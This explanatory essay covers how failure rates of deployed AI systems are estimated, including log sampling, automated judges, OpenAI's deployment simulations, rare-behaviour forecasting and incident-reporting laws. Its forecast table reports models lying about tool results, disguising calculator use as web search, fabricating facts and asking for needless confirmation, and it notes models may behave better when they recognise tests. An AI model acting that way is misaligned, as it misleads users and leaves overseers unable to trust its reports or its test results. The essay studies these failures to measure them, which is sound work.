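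Miles are an obvious denominator for self-driving car failures. Choosing one is harder in medicine, as *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains. A hospital could count every AI output, every decision in which a clinician responded to one, or every patient encounter in which AI was active. One hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs that nobody looks at, so counting outputs makes almost any system seem safe. The number of encounters is the easiest to estimate but includes those in which AI played a trivial role. Santoro thinks hospitals could count decisions if their records marked which ones involved AI, but most records don't.

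### Sampling logs with known fractions

A developer with production logs can estimate every measure without reading every session. To do this, it keeps all the failures it detects and a random sample of the remaining sessions, and records what fraction of each group it kept.

Suppose an automated judge reads all million sessions, catches 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. People then check every flagged session and 10,000 of the rest:

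| | Sessions | Real leaks | Sessions checked | Weight of each checked session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11,602 | 1,620 | 11,602 | 1 |
| Not flagged | 988,398 | 180 | 10,000 | 98.8 |

The checkers should find about two leaks among the 10,000 unflagged sessions. Each of these sessions represents 98.8 unflagged sessions, so the estimated total is 1,620 + 2 × 98.8, or about 1,818 leaks. The 95% interval for the base rate is about 0.16% to 0.23%. We can use the same weights to estimate the factor frequency and the risks with web access on and off, and then calculate the relative risk and the risk difference from those two risks.

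Checking 21,602 sessions chosen purely at random would take the same effort and give an interval of about 0.13% to 0.25%, which isn't much worse. But it would find only about 39 leaks. The log design finds more than 1,600, so it is much better for studying risk factors.

The estimate is least reliable for leaks that the judge misses. If the judge mostly misses leaks that happen with web access off, two records are too few to show this, and the relative risk will be too high. Mistakes by the human checkers also matter more in the unflagged sessions. If the checkers wrongly report a leak in 1 of every 1,000 unflagged sessions, they will add ten false leaks to the sample and 988 to the estimated total. A second person should therefore check every leak reported in these sessions, which takes little time because there are so few.

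Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly for their forecasts at OpenAI. They suggest that future versions could measure rarer failures by oversampling conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the resulting bias.

The developer also has to draw the random sample before it deletes the ordinary logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. After a year under rules like these, the logs could contain twelve months of detected violations and one month of everything else, which would make violations look about twelve times as common as they were.

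### When most flags are false

Without human checks, the judge's false flags can far outnumber the real failures when failures are rare. In the invented deployment, 800 of the 800,000 sessions with web access off leak data, a rate of 0.1%. The judge flags 720 of these leaks, but it also flags 7,992 of the 799,200 sessions without a leak. About 92% of its flags are therefore false, and the measured rate is 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true rate.

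The judge's errors also shrink the measured difference between groups. With web access on, the judge flags 900 sessions with real leaks and 1,990 sessions without a leak, for a measured rate of 1.45%. The relative risk appears to be 1.3 instead of 5, because most of the flagged sessions in both groups are false positives.

The developer can correct the rates with the judge's known error rates, as in the earlier formula for attack success, but small mistakes in those error rates can distort the result. If the developer believes the judge wrongly flags 1.1% of sessions when the true figure is 1%, the corrected leak rate with web access off comes out below zero. To measure a 1% false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 150,000 sessions that hadn't failed, while checking the sessions the judge flagged would take much less work.

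OpenAI describes the same problem in its estimates of mental health emergencies. Catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives, and small changes in method can greatly change the reported rate. People also disagree about the right label. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

### Simulating a deployment

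A developer may also want the failure rate of a model it hasn't released. Williams and colleagues estimate it by replaying old conversations. They choose user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next response. An automated judge labels the responses, and the share it labels as a given failure is the forecast. After the release, the same judge labels the model's real responses to check the forecast.

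The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The judge looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine concern behaviour such as inventing facts or lying about the results of a tool. The sample leaves out business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

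Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had made earlier models fail. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, for a total of 27 changes in rate to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the usual test did so in 7 (54%).

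That gap is slightly less impressive than it looks, because three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation got 9 out of 10 right and the hard prompts got 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got 8 right and the hard prompts got 9. Across all 20 kinds of failure, including those that the hard prompts don't cover, the simulation predicted 84% of the larger changes correctly.

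Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. But for GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts the researchers fixed before looking at the results, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. These are some of the forecasts, per 100,000 responses:

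| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted that it would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The old rate would have given a developer a better estimate, too low by only a factor of three.

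The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours. These included 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Nobody knows before the release which group a behaviour will be in.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The requests were then ones that users had actually sent to GPT-5.4, so any remaining error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they have since fixed. Tools whose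 results depend on the outside world, such as web searches, are harder to imitate, and a new feature could still change what people ask for.

Agreement between the forecast and the outcome doesn't show that either rate is correct, because the same judge produced both. The judge flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses as unsafe responses about self-harm. If it wrongly flagged one response in 27,000, false positives alone would explain that figure.

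OpenAI now uses the method for model releases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, July 2026) forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 responses from the largest GPT-5.6 model would violate OpenAI's harassment policy, but warned that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. To predict changes, OpenAI compared simulations of the new and old models, so that shared errors would cancel. It couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

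The method also works for coding agents, though another model has to imitate the tools so that an unreleased agent can't damage real systems. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that models rarely recognise the replay as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged nearly every conventional one, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, conventional tests would underestimate how often it fails in use.

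### What outsiders can estimate

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The resulting estimates of how often failures happen were off by 2.4-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. For most kinds of failure, the average error was below threefold. The replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

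Some of those results relied on reading the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't do. For the behaviours where the judge normally sees that reasoning, hiding it raised the average error from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

This gives an outsider the kind of rough range for the base rate that King and Zeng ask for. With a threefold error in either direction, the risk difference for a rare failure could still vary ninefold. Williams and colleagues also tested WildChat, which comes from ChatGPT users, only on OpenAI's models, so it may work less well for other companies' chatbots and would probably work badly for agents.

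### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including the failure. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 30 million conversations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast rare failures in use from much smaller tests. A model's response to a query is partly random, so a query that doesn't get a harmful answer the first time might get one on the thousandth try. They call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour the query's elicitation probability. When the behaviour is writing a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without repeating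 the query a million times.

They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the probability that only 1 in n queries reaches. For large n,

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. In practice this means that −log Q shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

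| One query in | Has at least this chance of a harmful answer | −log₁₀ Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million | 8 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million | 6 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 | 3.4 |

Someone who tested only 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. But according to the forecast, the worst query in a much larger deployment could be hundreds of times as dangerous as the worst one in the test.

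Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, the more dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% of those from a simpler statistical model.

The forecasts cover at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, while a popular chatbot gets billions. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which would be false if attackers changed their approach after each refusal. In the misuse experiments, a language model wrote all the queries after being told to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemicals or biological substances, so the forecasts describe a large number of queries like those. A developer would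 still need its logs to find out how many such queries real users send, and whether real attackers write similar ones.

### A rate built from public figures

When a company doesn't publish a failure rate, outsiders sometimes estimate one from available figures. Mengesha and colleagues did this for conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged either or failed to discourage it.

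The estimate of US chatbot users starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the US. After adjusting for ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main chatbots, which fell from about 75% to just over 60%, the estimated number of weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million to 243 million.

They multiplied those numbers by 0.15%, OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The monthly results add up to an exposure of about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They applied the same 0.15% to every month, so the exposure tripled only because the number of users grew.

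To estimate harmful conversations, they then assumed what share of chatbot responses were bad:

| Period | Assumed share of bad responses |
|---|---|
| January 2024 to July 2025 | 60% |
| August and September 2025 | 20% |
| October to December 2025 | 8% |

The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%, so Mengesha and colleagues conclude that chatbots became safer per use even as total harm increased.

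The fall in harm per use comes entirely from the three percentages in the table. If the share had stayed at 60%, there would have been 7.2 million harmful conversations in 2025 and harm per use would not have changed. The number of users and the 0.15% don't affect harm per use within any month, because they are used to calculate both the exposure and the harm.

Those percentages come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. In ordinary conversations about self-harm, the share of bad responses might be 6% rather than 60%. If every percentage were ten times too high, the estimated number of harmful conversations would be too, but the trend would be the same.

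The trend has some support. OpenAI estimates that its 2025 updates cut bad responses about self-harm by 65% in real use, close to the assumed fall from 20% to 8%. The earlier and larger fall from 60% to 20% has no such support. Clinicians who compared the October version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on hard conversations found 52% fewer bad answers, which would reduce a 60% rate to 29%, still above the assumed 8%.

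The estimate also assumes that every other chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT and at the same time. If the others, which had a little over a third of traffic by late 2025, had stayed at 60%, there would have been about 5 million harmful conversations that year, and harm per use would have fallen by roughly a quarter instead of nearly half.

Mengesha and colleagues assign a weight of only 59% to their conclusion, 32% to no clear classification, and 10% to the risk per use having grown. That caution seems right because, although the tripling of exposure is fairly believable, the public figures don't show how much safer chatbots became for people in crisis.

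### Incidents divided by usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar for all of generative AI. Trout works at a company that insures AI systems and would benefit from a measure like deaths per mile. The paper combined several counts of incidents into one index and several measures of use into another, each relative to its 2023 level. By 2025, the incident index had grown to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the use index to 19 times, so the ratio of incidents to use had fallen by about 80%.

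This 80% fall could reflect less reporting rather than lower risk per use, because recorded incidents divided by use gives the risk multiplied by the probability that a failure is reported. The ratio would have fallen just as far if the risk had stayed the same but the press had stopped covering four-fifths of ordinary failures because they were no longer news. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that underreporting in the AI Incident Database is growing.

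The incident index also mixes news reports and lawsuits with accounts that Anthropic banned and content that OpenAI removed. A company that hires more moderators will remove more content, which makes its product look worse. The one comparison that takes both incidents and usage from a single company shows a much smaller change. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. That comparison covers a shorter period and has its own problems, but it is a reason not to rely on the 80% figure.

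Trout and colleagues removed one or two data sources at a time and found that the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. No single source is therefore responsible for the result, but it could still reflect a bias shared by most of the incident counts, such as a fall in the share of failures that people report.

### Who holds the denominators

Companies that develop or deploy AI systems hold most of the numbers needed to calculate a proper rate. Ezell and colleagues point out that incident databases lack the logs these companies keep. Even the companies' logs are incomplete, because OpenAI and Anthropic let some approved customers opt out of data storage. For hiring software, Santoro finds that we know nearly all large US employers use applicant tracking systems, but we don't know how many individual decisions AI affects. Vendors don't report that number, and no regulator collects it.

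Santoro also wants medical denominators broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. This breakdown would show how common each factor is, which is needed to compare the groups' risks.

The reporting laws mostly require companies to report failures, but not how much their systems are used. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. California's law for frontier developers, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of companies and the most severe events, and don't require public disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. Self-driving cars are an exception in California, where companies testing them must report mileage as well as collisions.

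The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a failure rate. Besides incident reports, it requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after release, and a code of practice asks for similar monitoring of the most capable general-purpose models. The data could include how often the systems are used. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, neither text specifies how to analyse the data, and nothing requires the authorities to combine incident reports from different parts of the EU system or publish them.

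In April 2026, Santoro expected the Act's incident reporting to begin that August. But in July, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This presumably delays incident reporting for those systems too. The duties for general-purpose models are separate, so the postponement shouldn't affect them.

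Insurers may get usage data sooner than regulators. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers arrange with model providers to track how much each customer uses AI, much as some car insurers already track driving. An insurer could combine this data with its own claims records to calculate claims per use, though it would have little reason to share the results with competitors.
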